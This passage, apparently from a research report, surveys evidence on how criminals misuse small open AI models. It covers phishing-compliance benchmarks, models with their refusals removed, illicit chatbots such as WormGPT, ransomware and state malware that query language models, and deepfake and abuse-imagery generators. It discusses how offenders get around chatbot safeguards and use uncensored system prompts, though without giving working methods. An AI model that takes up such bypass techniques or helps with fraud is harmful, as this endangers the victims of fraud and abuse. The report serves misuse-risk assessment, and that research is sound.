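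The result is striking, but the experiment was very small, and ten other people had dropped out before the end. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The two partners also recommended different apps, which may explain some of the gap. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

The software around the model helped it considerably by keeping summaries of earlier days, delaying replies and restarting conversations that had gone quiet. Similar software might also help a small model, but the experiment did not include one.

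### What models agree to write

In other studies, researchers prompt models to write scam material and check whether they comply. This is much cheaper than an experiment on people, and it has produced more direct evidence about small models. It measures compliance and, to some extent, writing ability, but nobody receives the messages.

In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) gave 800 phishing requests to eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, all running offline. The requests were for web pages, emails, text messages and phone scripts, in equal numbers. The table shows the share of requests that produced what they counted as usable phishing material. The last column averages all four kinds.

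| Model | Parameters (billions) | Emails | Web pages | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 79.5% | 64.5% | 73% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 8 | 26.5% | 13.0% | 28% |
| Vicuna 13B | 13 | 97.5% | 84.0% | 95% |
| Phi-3 14B | 14 | 89.0% | 82.0% | 86% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 24 | 85.5% | 68.5% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 51% |

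The rates range from 15% to 73% among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and among the larger models they fall as size increases. The developer's safety training evidently matters much more than the number of parameters. Models could also recognise a request as phishing and still fulfil it. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, matched the final labels for 95% of the requests when used as a classifier.

The researchers also recorded how often a model gave any substantial answer, which helps to separate willingness from ability. Qwen2.5 7B answered 79.5% of the email requests, and every answer was usable. It answered 90.5% of the web page requests but produced something usable for only 64.5%. DeepSeek-R1 8B answered 60% of the email requests and produced usable text for only 26.5%. So at least one 7-billion-parameter model could write a usable phishing email whenever it answered, but it had more difficulty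 with deceptive web pages.

Llama 3.1 8B looks the safest in the table, but that is weak evidence of what it could write with its refusals removed. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) included a version like that in a UK AI Security Institute study, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They worked with law enforcement experts to write series of 12 requests for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating company executives. They put these to 14 models in various settings and collected about 20,000 answers.

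Another model graded each answer from 1 to 6 on how ready the material was to use, and again on how the information compared with what a person could find through a web search. For readiness, 88.5% of answers scored 2 or lower, meaning they were refusals or gave only general information. For the comparison with web search, 67.5% scored 2 or lower, meaning they were refusals or gave nothing better than basic search results.

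A version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to remove its refusals scored highest for producing ready-to-use material. On requests that did not reveal their criminal purpose, its predicted average score was 3.26, which falls between a draft that needs more work and something ready to use. A similarly modified model with 24 billion parameters scored lower. Across all 14 models, Mai and colleagues saw no clear tendency for larger or newer ones to score higher.

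The larger models' safety training lowered their scores, so the test could not show how much they might have helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 1.45, may therefore have more knowledge about fraud than an 8-billion-parameter model. This may not matter to someone choosing a model to misuse, however, because a stronger model that refuses would not help them.

The modified Llama scored 2.85 for information, where 3 means that an answer organises material more efficiently than manual research. This suggests that the model saves a little time compared with using a search engine. But no one in the study used a search engine, and the comparison depends on experts' views of what would be easy to find. Mai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

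A version of OpenAI's o4-mini that could search the web scored lower than the ordinary version, with 1.94 versus 2.08 for ready-to-use material and 2.38 versus 2.66 for information. The search version may have had stronger safeguards, so this is not good evidence that search makes a model less helpful to a fraudster.

None of these scores predicts how many people a scam would deceive. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people and found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

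### Whether political persuasion carries over to fraud

The finding from political persuasion research most likely to apply to fraud is that size matters less once a model can write coherently and stay on topic. A phishing email must be coherent and on topic, and GuardPhish suggests that some 7-billion-parameter models can write one. Czybik and colleagues found equal click rates for generic emails written by people and by models, which also fits this finding. For a simple message sent to many people, a model well under 10 billion parameters is probably good enough, although it may be almost no better than copying an old phishing email.

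In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. People were persuaded by information instead, with each extra factual claim adding about 0.3 points. In the phishing experiment, by contrast, personal emails got about two and a half times as many clicks as generic ones. Mentioning the recipient's own work makes an email seem genuine, which has little to do with the strength of an argument. To write such an email, a model has to pick the right facts out of messy web pages and avoid confusing two people with the same name. A small model could be worse at that even if it writes as well as a larger one.

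The outcomes are also hard to compare. A 6-point shift on an opinion scale cannot be converted into the number of people who would send money to a stranger. Akbulut and colleagues measured both beliefs and actions, including a decision about real money, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. They found that the effects differed by subject and between the UK, the US and India, and they recommend testing a model in the setting where it might do harm. That is a good reason not to infer a size threshold for fraud from the political results.

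Another difference from fraud is that the political experiments paid people to take part. In real life, getting voters to talk to a chatbot is expensive, according to research reviewed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). Fraudsters have trouble getting attention too, but they can profit even if nearly everyone ignores them. They can also drop anyone who seems suspicious and concentrate on the few who reply.

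Small models are most likely to fall short in long scams, because the model has to keep track of its earlier messages and respond to someone's feelings for weeks. *PerSo* (2026), a test of the social skills involved in persuasion, offers weak evidence of this. When models reasoned before answering, scores rose between 4 billion and 35 billion parameters and then stayed level up to 397 billion. Without reasoning, scores kept rising with size. The test had no human targets, so it doesn't show whether the weaker models would lose a victim's trust.

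A small model that could keep that trust might matter a great deal. Gressel and colleagues interviewed people who had worked inside romance-scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. Some said cost was the main obstacle to automating the conversations, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to commercial models. A model that runs on the criminals' own computers would avoid those fees.

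## Fraud and malware cases in which the model is known

Criminals could run small models on their own computers, but nobody knows how many do. Most reports of AI-assisted crime do not name a model, and investigators can rarely tell from a phishing email which one wrote it. Other evidence sometimes identifies the model. Some malware contains the name of the model it calls. If a service sells chatbot access to criminals, its source code or network traffic may reveal the model, or the seller may name it. Companies that run closed models can also search their records. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude in a data theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*.

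When a model runs on a laptop, its developer has no record of how it is used. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes the evidence of misuse as anecdotal for this reason. For example, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, but the article does not identify the model or say whether its answers were any good. A fraudster who drafts emails offline and sends them from an ordinary account may leave no trace of the model. The shortage of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that people seldom misuse small models.

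Official figures on fraud losses don't settle the matter either. They mostly add up what victims report, and victims rarely know whether a person or a model wrote to them, let alone which model. The totals can also rise because more victims report their losses or because criminals hire more staff. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites an earlier study that found more reports of cryptocurrency scams after the release of ChatGPT than before it. AI may have helped the scammers, but the scams may also have been growing anyway.

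### WormGPT

In the best-known case, a Portuguese programmer began selling WormGPT on a hacking forum in 2023, advertising the chatbot as an alternative to ChatGPT for "illegal stuff". The programmer told Krebs on Security (2023) that it ran on GPT-J 6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and that about 200 customers had paid for it. There is no independent confirmation of either claim.

The main outside test of WormGPT came from SlashNext, a company that sells AI-based security. It asked WormGPT for an email that would pressure an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". This was the company's own opinion, and it reported no comparison with a template or an email written by a human fraudster. WormGPT's seller said the model was no different from other uncensored models or from ChatGPT with its safeguards bypassed. By August 2023 the seller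 had started to block requests about ransomware and financial crime.

For *Malla*, a study of illicit chatbots, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to buy WormGPT. They paid but never received access, and other buyers complained of the same thing. The researchers traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to the service's two cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023. The seller claimed more than twice that many customers, although some may have paid in other ways. The case is good evidence that people would pay for a chatbot without restrictions. But nobody measured whether WormGPT's emails deceived more people than a template would, so it is weak evidence of what a 6-billion-parameter model adds to fraud.

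### Other illicit chatbots

Lin and colleagues studied 14 paid services, including WormGPT, and 198 free chatbots on two public platforms, all from 2023. They identified the model behind seven of the paid services, and six of those used OpenAI models. Of the free chatbots, 196 also ran on closed models, from OpenAI or Anthropic, and two ran on Pygmalion-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. But the platforms decided which models to offer, so the free chatbots do not show what offenders would choose to run at home.

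The seventh paid service, FreedomGPT, used a modified version of Meta's open model Llama 2, apparently the 7-billion-parameter version. This allows a rare comparison between a small model and larger ones in services that criminals could buy. Lin and colleagues took 31 requests from the sellers' advertisements (21 for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites) and sent each one to every service three times. The table gives the share of answers that met basic standards of quality.

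| Service | Model | Code that compiled | Readable emails | Working web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreedomGPT | Modified Llama 2 | 21% | 87% | 0% |
| WolfGPT | OpenAI Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% | 20% |
| DarkGPT | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% | 33% |
| EscapeGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| BadGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% | 13% |
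| XXXGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 27% |

FreedomGPT did about as well as most of the others on emails, but produced much less usable code than the best services and no working web pages. GuardPhish later found a similar gap between emails and web pages for some 7-billion-parameter models. Each service gave only 15 answers for emails and 15 for web pages, so small differences mean little. The three services that ran on GPT-3.5 also had very different results, probably because some were better at getting past its refusals.

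To test how convincing the emails were, the researchers showed 83 US adults a mixture of genuine emails, older phishing emails and phishing emails written by the illicit chatbots. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the older ones. Most of the chatbots' emails urgently demanded account details or money, which made people suspicious, while the older ones more often invited the reader to get in touch or open a document. The test hid senders' addresses and web links, which people normally use to spot phishing. Still, the results give no sign that these chatbots wrote more convincing phishing emails than criminals already had.

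The services also did poorly at writing attack code. The researchers asked nine of them for programs to exploit two published software flaws. Of the 50 programs, 22 compiled, but none exploited either flaw. Seven programs succeeded against a deliberately insecure training website, so some services could write a generic attack but could not adapt it to a real target.

The services also depended on OpenAI keeping its models available. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired its Davinci models in January 2024. A seller who had downloaded a model could keep using it, which is a reason to expect later services to use open models.

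It is unclear whether the malicious chatbots WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT run on small open models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined both in late 2025. WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, and its makers would not say what model it used. KawaiiGPT was free and had a claimed 500-plus registered users. Its creator described it as a custom-built model, but Unit 42 could not confirm this. An update to users mentioned work involving Grok and Claude, which are commercial models.

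Unit 42 got working but basic attack code from both services and concluded that they lower the barrier to cybercrime. But its own researchers wrote the requests and judged the answers, so the test does not show that a beginner could carry out an attack with the code. Unit 42 also acknowledged that one of the KawaiiGPT scripts did little new. A criminal could probably have found a similar script ready-made, although a chatbot can change a script on request.

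### Malware that calls an open model

Researchers at New York University made PromptLock, a ransomware program that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write some of its code as it ran. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. During testing, the researchers uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus software to check. The security company ESET found it there in August 2025. ESET (2025) named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but said that it was probably a prototype and that nobody had seen it in a real attack. After the discovery made the news, the researchers confirmed to CyberScoop that the program was theirs.

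Ransomware can encrypt, copy or delete files without a model. Md Raz, a doctoral student on the team, told CyberScoop that the model made the code completely different each time, which could make attacks harder to track. The model also selected which files to target and wrote a ransom note that referred to them. An ordinary program can search for files by name, but it cannot easily determine how valuable an unfamiliar document is to its owner.

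The team's paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), compares gpt-oss-20b with the larger gpt-oss-120b on a simulated home computer, a company server and an industrial controller. Each machine held a few hundred files, ten of them sensitive. On average, gpt-oss-20b identified 63% of the sensitive files and gpt-oss-120b 69%. Both models did worst on the controller, where the important files were often technical settings that did not look private.

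The larger model also refused more often. When the program prompted it to read the selected files, it succeeded in only 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the machine, compared with 90% to 100% for gpt-oss-20b. The smaller model made more coding mistakes and needed more attempts to correct them, but it was more useful for this step because it refused less often. An attacker could remove that advantage by using a version of the larger model that does not refuse.

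Both models have at least 10 billion parameters. The researchers ran them on a separate server, which the malware contacted over a network. An attacker who does the same can use a model far too large to run on the victim's computer, so this kind of malware does not need a small model.

In June 2025 Google's threat researchers found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using an open model in real attacks. The group's malware posed as an image generator while it stole information in the background. Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL, and Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, calls it LAMEHUG. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to generate short Windows commands that would collect documents and details of the computer. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers. Google described this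 as the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

The model's contribution was small. Hackers normally write such commands into the malware, and a state-backed group hardly needs help with them. Getting them from a model may have made the program harder for antivirus software to recognise, because the commands were not in the file. But it also made the malware dependent on Hugging Face, the company whose servers ran the model, which could have cut off access. A much smaller model might have written commands this short, but the attackers had little reason to look for one while Hugging Face was running the larger model for them.

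### Model servers open to the internet

People who run models at home sometimes leave them open to strangers. *Silent Brothers*, by the security company SentinelOne, describes a search for exposed copies of Ollama, a popular program for running open models. SentinelOne worked with Censys, which maps devices on the internet, and over 293 days they found 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

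Many of the models were small. The most common families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were on 26% of the servers, and models with 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion were nearly as common. Most of the models were in 4-bit form, which suggests that owners chose models to fit ordinary hardware.

Few of the servers showed clear signs of intended misuse. SentinelOne found at least 201, or about 0.1%, with standard "uncensored" instructions telling the model to ignore its safety limits. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), the researchers could read the standing instructions of roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. This broader measure covers about 2% of all the models observed, but the instructions of the other three quarters are unknown.

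Both figures describe how owners had set up the models, not what people asked them, so neither is a rate of abuse. Someone might want an uncensored model to write violent fiction, and a fraudster might get what they need from a model with its usual instructions. A SentinelOne executive told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but the published figures do not show how much. The survey also covered only models exposed to the public internet, so it presumably missed those run by careful criminals.

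SentinelOne warns that criminals could also use a stranger's exposed server to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. Even someone without a suitable computer could then produce large volumes of text cheaply, and the messages would be hard to trace to their author.

### What offenders on forums use

Forum posts are better evidence of what offenders choose when they have several options. Hughes and colleagues gathered 97,895 discussions related to AI, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, from a collection of posts held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre at the University of Cambridge. They analysed about 3,200 closely and later added discussions up to July 2026.

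Most people who used AI chose mainstream chatbots, and there was a busy trade in accounts for them. Many asked for free access to WormGPT and similar services, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had succeeded with them. In a 2024 post, people claiming to have made one such service, which also ran on GPT-J 6B, said that anyone could get equal or better results by bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards.

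By late 2024, ways around the safeguards of mainstream chatbots often stopped working within days, so forum members began to share methods for open models that run offline. These methods keep working because the model does not change. But Hughes and colleagues describe these models as slower, demanding on hardware and generally far less useful. When the researchers ran gpt-oss-20b on their own computers to sort the forum discussions, about 80% of those it selected were relevant, but it put almost all of them in the wrong category.

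The forums contain at least one report of local models being used to deceive people. In 2025 a user wrote that others had given a "local AI" a profile, photos and videos and let it answer messages in a sexual impersonation scheme. The user added that a complicated question would expose it. This is one person's second-hand account and does not name the model, but it fits the concern that small models will perform poorly in long conversations.

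Many offenders had little need for a model of any size. They could already buy or copy scripts, website templates and instructions. Beginners often found these more useful than chatbot code, which they did not know how to fix. AI helped more with schemes that make a little money from each of many attempts, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising revenue, running social media bots and some romance scams. A small model could probably do some of this work, but so can a mainstream chatbot, which has little reason to refuse requests for blog posts or friendly messages.

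The main change in early 2026 was that many more forum members used Claude for coding, mostly for ordinary programming tasks that any business might have. Fraudsters also began to cheat one another with fake offers of Claude accounts. Hughes and colleagues report no similar move towards small models, although they may have missed one. They counted mentions of ChatGPT, Claude and other commercial products, but not of Llama or Qwen, so their comparison with open models depends on the discussions they read. The forums are also open to anyone, and more professional criminals may avoid them. The researchers reply that if criminals had found AI tools that worked well, other people would probably be selling versions of them on the forums by now.

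Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is more alarming, describing a move by attackers from early experiments to "industrial-scale application" of AI. Google draws on activity in its Gemini chatbot and investigations of real break-ins, so it sees state-backed groups and professional criminals who may never post on an open forum. Both accounts could be right about the offenders they cover. But Gemini is a closed model, and Google's records of its use don't cover what the same attackers do with small models on their own machines.

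## Harassment, sexual images and cloned voices

Offenders who use small language models for fraud leave little evidence. There is much more evidence about fake sexual images, because many people adapt image generators to produce such images and publish the adapted versions online. Some of those generators have about 1 billion parameters, an eighth as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Harassment takes less expertise than hacking or chemistry, so gaps in a model's knowledge matter less.

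### Abusive text

In June 2022 the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released a language model called GPT-4chan. Kilcher made it by further training GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter open model that WormGPT's seller later claimed to use, on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist and misogynistic abuse is routine. Kilcher then let bots running the model post there. The Gradient (2022) reports that the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 within 24 hours. A person writing one post a minute for eight hours a day would take about a month to write 15,000.

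Users soon suspected a bot. According to The Next Web, the biggest clue was its many empty replies, rather than the text it wrote. People who leave the text blank normally attach an image, which the model could not do. After 48 hours, many users had identified that bot, but most did not realise that Kilcher was running others. However, the board was an easy place for a bot to pass as a person, since readers there have little reason to expect a stranger to be coherent or polite.

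It is much less clear that GPT-4chan harmed anyone. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, withdrew it after more than 1,400 downloads, and several people posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher asked critics for one concrete harm that older models, or even a simple script, could not have caused. The Gradient replied that the release saved a would-be harasser a lot of work, and that the lack of a known victim after a few days proved very little. Vee (2022) adds in *Automated Trolling* that people normally have to go looking for the board's abuse, whereas a model can produce it in quantity anywhere. Those are good reasons to expect harm, but nobody appears to have documented a targeted campaign that used the model. One of its critics did receive transphobic and other hateful messages, but people apparently wrote those without the model's help.

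A harasser who can already write insults, or copy them from the web, learns little from a model. But copied messages are repetitive, which makes them easier to filter, while a model can word each one differently and refer to the victim's own posts. It can also answer every reply at any hour. A model helps less with writing abuse in a language the harasser doesn't speak, since free translation software already does that. Small models may lose track of long conversations, which would spoil a romance scam but hardly matters for harassment.

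Getting the messages to the victim is probably harder than writing them. Kilcher argued that logins on most websites would defeat the posting method used on 4chan, and even 4chan eventually blocked it. Volume also matters less when there is only one victim, because fifty threats in a day can frighten someone badly and a person can write that many without a model. A model would help most if someone wanted to harass hundreds of people at once or to look like a crowd. No published trial seems to have measured how much it would help, so any estimate is a guess.

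A larger model does not seem to write more abusively than a small one. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), from DeepMind, compares unprompted text from models with 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the smaller model averaged 0.072 and the larger 0.075, both below the 0.098 for their training text. This comparison does not measure how well the models would harass someone on request. But GPT-4chan also suggests that size matters little, because it became abusive through further training on a particular kind of text, with no change in size. Safety training in newer models is not much of an obstacle, because people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable it, as Casper and colleagues note.

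### Fake sexual images

The realistic alternative to an AI image generator is photo-editing software, which people used to make fake sexual images long before AI, because a search engine can only find images that already exist. Making a convincing fake with such software took skill and time, or money to pay someone else. A generator removes the need for skill, so its uplift for an unskilled person is large. No trial is needed to establish this, because making and sharing the image is itself the harm.

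Very small models were enough to start the problem of AI-generated nudes. In 2019, a program called DeepNude turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. *Small models, big threats*, a RAND paper (Puri, 2026), reports that DeepNude ran on a variant of pix2pix, a lightweight model for altering images, and that copies of the program still contribute to sexual extortion.

Open diffusion models followed in 2021 and 2022. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step until the picture matches a written description. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) calls them a marked step up from face-swapping tools, for people with and without technical expertise. The table gives approximate sizes for pix2pix and some of the best-known open diffusion models.

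| Model | Year | Parameters | Memory to load at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| pix2pix and its high-resolution version | 2016–2017 | 50 to 200 million | 0.1 to 0.4 GB |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 1 billion | 2 GB |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 3.5 billion | 7 GB |
| Flux.1 | 2024 | 12 billion, without the part that reads the prompt | 24 GB |

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched one model-sharing site for versions of image generators that people had adapted to depict real individuals. They found 34,439 by the end of 2024, with almost 15 million downloads in total. They then looked more closely at variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on two sites. About 2,000 of these depicted real people, 96% of them women, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

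Of the 34,439 variants, 80% were low-rank adaptations, or LoRAs. This method of fine-tuning leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, so it takes far less memory than ordinary fine-tuning. Creators and tutorials described making a variant with as few as 20 pictures of a person and about 15 minutes on a computer with 24 GB of graphics memory. Hawkins and colleagues call that hardware consumer-grade, though few ordinary laptops have that much graphics memory. Most users don't need it, because they can download a variant someone else has made. Just 2,804 accounts had uploaded all the variants, and one of them had uploaded 975.

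Downloads are only a rough guide to harm, because one person might never use a variant while another might make thousands of images with it. Not every fake portrait is sexual, either. About 14.5% of the variants carried the tag "sexy", and well under 1% carried "nude" or "nsfw", but the site bans sexual depictions of real people, so creators have good reason to avoid such tags. The researchers also could not count anything shared privately.

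Flux.1 has 12 billion parameters, which puts it above this report's limit of 10 billion. Uploads of deepfake variants jumped around the time of its release in August 2024, and by December the site was receiving almost 2,400 a month. Of the Flux variants that the researchers labelled by hand, 29% depicted real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion ones. Flux also differed in design and image quality, so its size may not explain its popularity. People had already been sharing deepfake variants for almost two years when Flux came out, and for most of that time the available Stable Diffusion models were much smaller. The jump also weakens the argument that releasing another open model adds little risk when similar ones are already available.

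### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source models as the "tool of choice" for offenders who make such imagery with AI, because the models run privately and without moderation. Some dark-web forums ban members who try to use cloud services, for fear that the companies could trace them. Casper and colleagues also call modified open-weight diffusion models the most common tools for making this imagery, but they rely partly on earlier IWF research, so their claim does not independently confirm the IWF's.

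In 2025, the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it counted in all of 2025.

The increase in still images looks less steep over a longer period. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 15,036 images and videos across 2024 and 2025, which implies about 7,000 still images in 2024. Still images therefore fell in 2025, as videos rose sharply, and rose again in 2026. IWF's analysts say that some offenders switched to video as several open video models became available. The counts also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* counts 4,586 AI-generated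 images for 2025, slightly more than the later figure, out of 449,298 abuse images of all kinds, or about 1%.

IWF does not record the size of the models used to make this material. Open video models released in 2025 ranged from about 1 billion parameters to well over 10 billion, so small models may have contributed little to the rise in videos. IWF says many of the images and videos come from people with powerful hardware who use complex methods that can take months to master.

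Other offenders need almost no skill, because "nudify" apps make the images for them. IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 said they were victims of such apps, and 11 boys were involved in making or circulating the images. In South Korea in 2024, fake sexual images spread through more than 200 schools, universities and military units, and over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. When an app runs on its operator's computers, the model's size affects the operator's costs but makes little difference to the user.

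British children are also reporting more fake sexual images of themselves. Under-18s can ask a service called Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the children believed to be fake or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

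### Cloned voices

AI models can imitate a person's voice saying a new sentence, which a search engine cannot do. Models that generate speech can be very small. According to Puri, the open model MelGAN has fewer than 10 million parameters, less than a six-hundredth as many as GPT-J. MelGAN performs only the last stage, turning a description of the sound into audio, so a complete voice-cloning system needs more parameters. Most open voice-cloning systems have between a few hundred million and a few billion.

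People often miss synthetic faces and voices. Puri cites an experiment by Bray and colleagues (2023) in which participants identified fake faces about 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing. The faces came from StyleGAN2, which has fewer than 1 billion parameters. Warren and colleagues (2024) found that listeners detected about 60% of the synthetic clips in a collection made with MelGAN and other lightweight models.

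The audio figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people also mistook real voices for synthetic ones, since a listener who calls every clip fake will detect all the fakes. The test also differs from a phone call because participants knew that some clips were fake and could listen for flaws. A frightened parent on a bad line has neither advantage, but knows what their own child sounds like.

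Both generators are several years old, and output from newer ones is harder to detect. IWF says its experts can often recognise an AI-generated image only because they know the victim and know the event never happened, which few other people would know. The most recent abuse videos also include AI-generated children's voices.

There is less evidence about voice cloning in fraud. Puri cites a survey by the security company McAfee in which 25% of US adults said that they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. The share of adults who were targets could be much lower. If each person answered for themselves and 20 others, a rate of about 1.4% would produce that result. People also can't easily tell a cloned voice from a good impression. Fraudsters pretended to be relatives in trouble long before they could copy a voice, and nobody appears to have measured how much more often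 they succeed with a clone.

In sexual extortion, an offender threatens to publish a sexual image unless the victim pays or sends more images. Offenders used to need a real image, often one they had tricked the victim into sending. With an image generator, they may need only an ordinary photograph from social media. Puri links generative models to what the FBI called a "global sextortion crisis", but gives no figure for how many cases involved a fake image.

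The cost of computing is unlikely to stop many of these offenders. Puri took past cases of disinformation, phishing, voice fraud and deepfakes, broke each into tasks, and estimated the computing power needed to repeat them using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten Nvidia chips of a type launched in 2017, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than even the highest estimates. Puri assumes that models of this size are good enough for the campaigns to work, but acknowledges that this is not fully proven.

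### Comparing image generators with language models

A model with 1 billion parameters can make a convincing picture of a chosen person, but that is weak evidence about whether a language model of the same size could help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. An image generator has to store what things look like, but its user decides what to show, and it doesn't have to plan a long task or recover from its own mistakes. The user can see at once whether a picture is good and try again if it isn't, whereas a beginner may not notice a mistake in a laboratory procedure.

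The spread of fine-tuned image generators is more relevant to language models. A few thousand people adapted the generators, and others downloaded the adapted versions millions of times. A small language model trained for a narrow task could spread in the same way, like the 4-billion-parameter model trained to take control of Linux computers.

Writing short messages is the language task most like generating images, because the user can judge each result immediately and discard the failures. Small models already write passable insults and phishing emails. Without a model, most people could still write or copy such messages, but few could make a realistic fake photograph of someone they know. A small image generator can therefore provide far more uplift than a much larger language model that writes abuse.

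## How fast abilities move into smaller models

The best-studied small models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models of the same size can do more. The faster the size needed for a given ability falls, the sooner the findings about the older models will go out of date.

### The size needed for a given score

Puri used the scores of more than 5,000 open models on Hugging Face's public ranking to estimate how fast abilities move into smaller models. Each score was an average over six tests of following instructions, reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge. For each date, Puri took the models that had passed a given score and found the size at the 25th percentile, so a quarter of them were that small or smaller. For a score of 35%, that size fell roughly tenfold in a year, probably the year to spring 2025. The highest score on the ranking was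 52%.

If the fall was steady, the size needed halved every

12 / log₂(10) ≈ 3.6 months.

At that rate, an ability that requires 80 billion parameters today would require 8 billion in a year. But Puri's measure depends partly on which models people upload. If hobbyists publish hundreds of variants of an 8-billion-parameter model that already passes, the 25th percentile can drop even though no smaller model has gained the ability.

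Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, got nearly the same answer with a different method. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. Effective size is the number of parameters a model from a reference family would need to get the same score, so an 8-billion-parameter model that scores the same as a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. To estimate effective sizes, they trained small reference models, measured how prediction errors shrink as size grows, and used larger published models to link those errors to test scores.

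Among 29 open models, the highest density reached by any date grew exponentially:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B,

where t is the date in days and A is about 0.007. The density therefore doubled every ln(2) / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. A later version of the study covers 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025 and gives 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. That is about elevenfold a year.

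The agreement with Puri is weaker evidence than it looks, because both studies used open models from much the same years and shared two tests. The densing law also comes from a team that develops small models, and its main example is one of them. That model, MiniCPM 2.4B, came out four months after Mistral 7B and matched it with about a third of the parameters. The trend also can't continue for long at a fixed score. Two years at the same rate would let a model with about 60 million parameters match Mistral 7B, which seems very unlikely.

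A rough calculation from other figures gives a slower rate. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Its *Open-weight models* estimates that the number of training tokens per active parameter grows 3.1-fold a year. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, which equals the square of the parameters times the tokens per parameter. The number of parameters needed would therefore fall by a factor of √(6 × 3.1) ≈ 4.3 a year, halving about every six months. This result is approximate because the two estimates cover different sets of models.

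Prices have fallen at a similar speed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given test score drops five- to tenfold a year, but part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers rather than better models. The model size needed for a given score on ordinary tests could therefore shrink tenfold a year, but that rate is probably near the top of the plausible range.

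### Gemma 4 and the generation before it

One family of models shows how uneven the improvement is. The table gives scores from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* for four models released in spring 2026 and for the largest Gemma 3 model, released about a year earlier.

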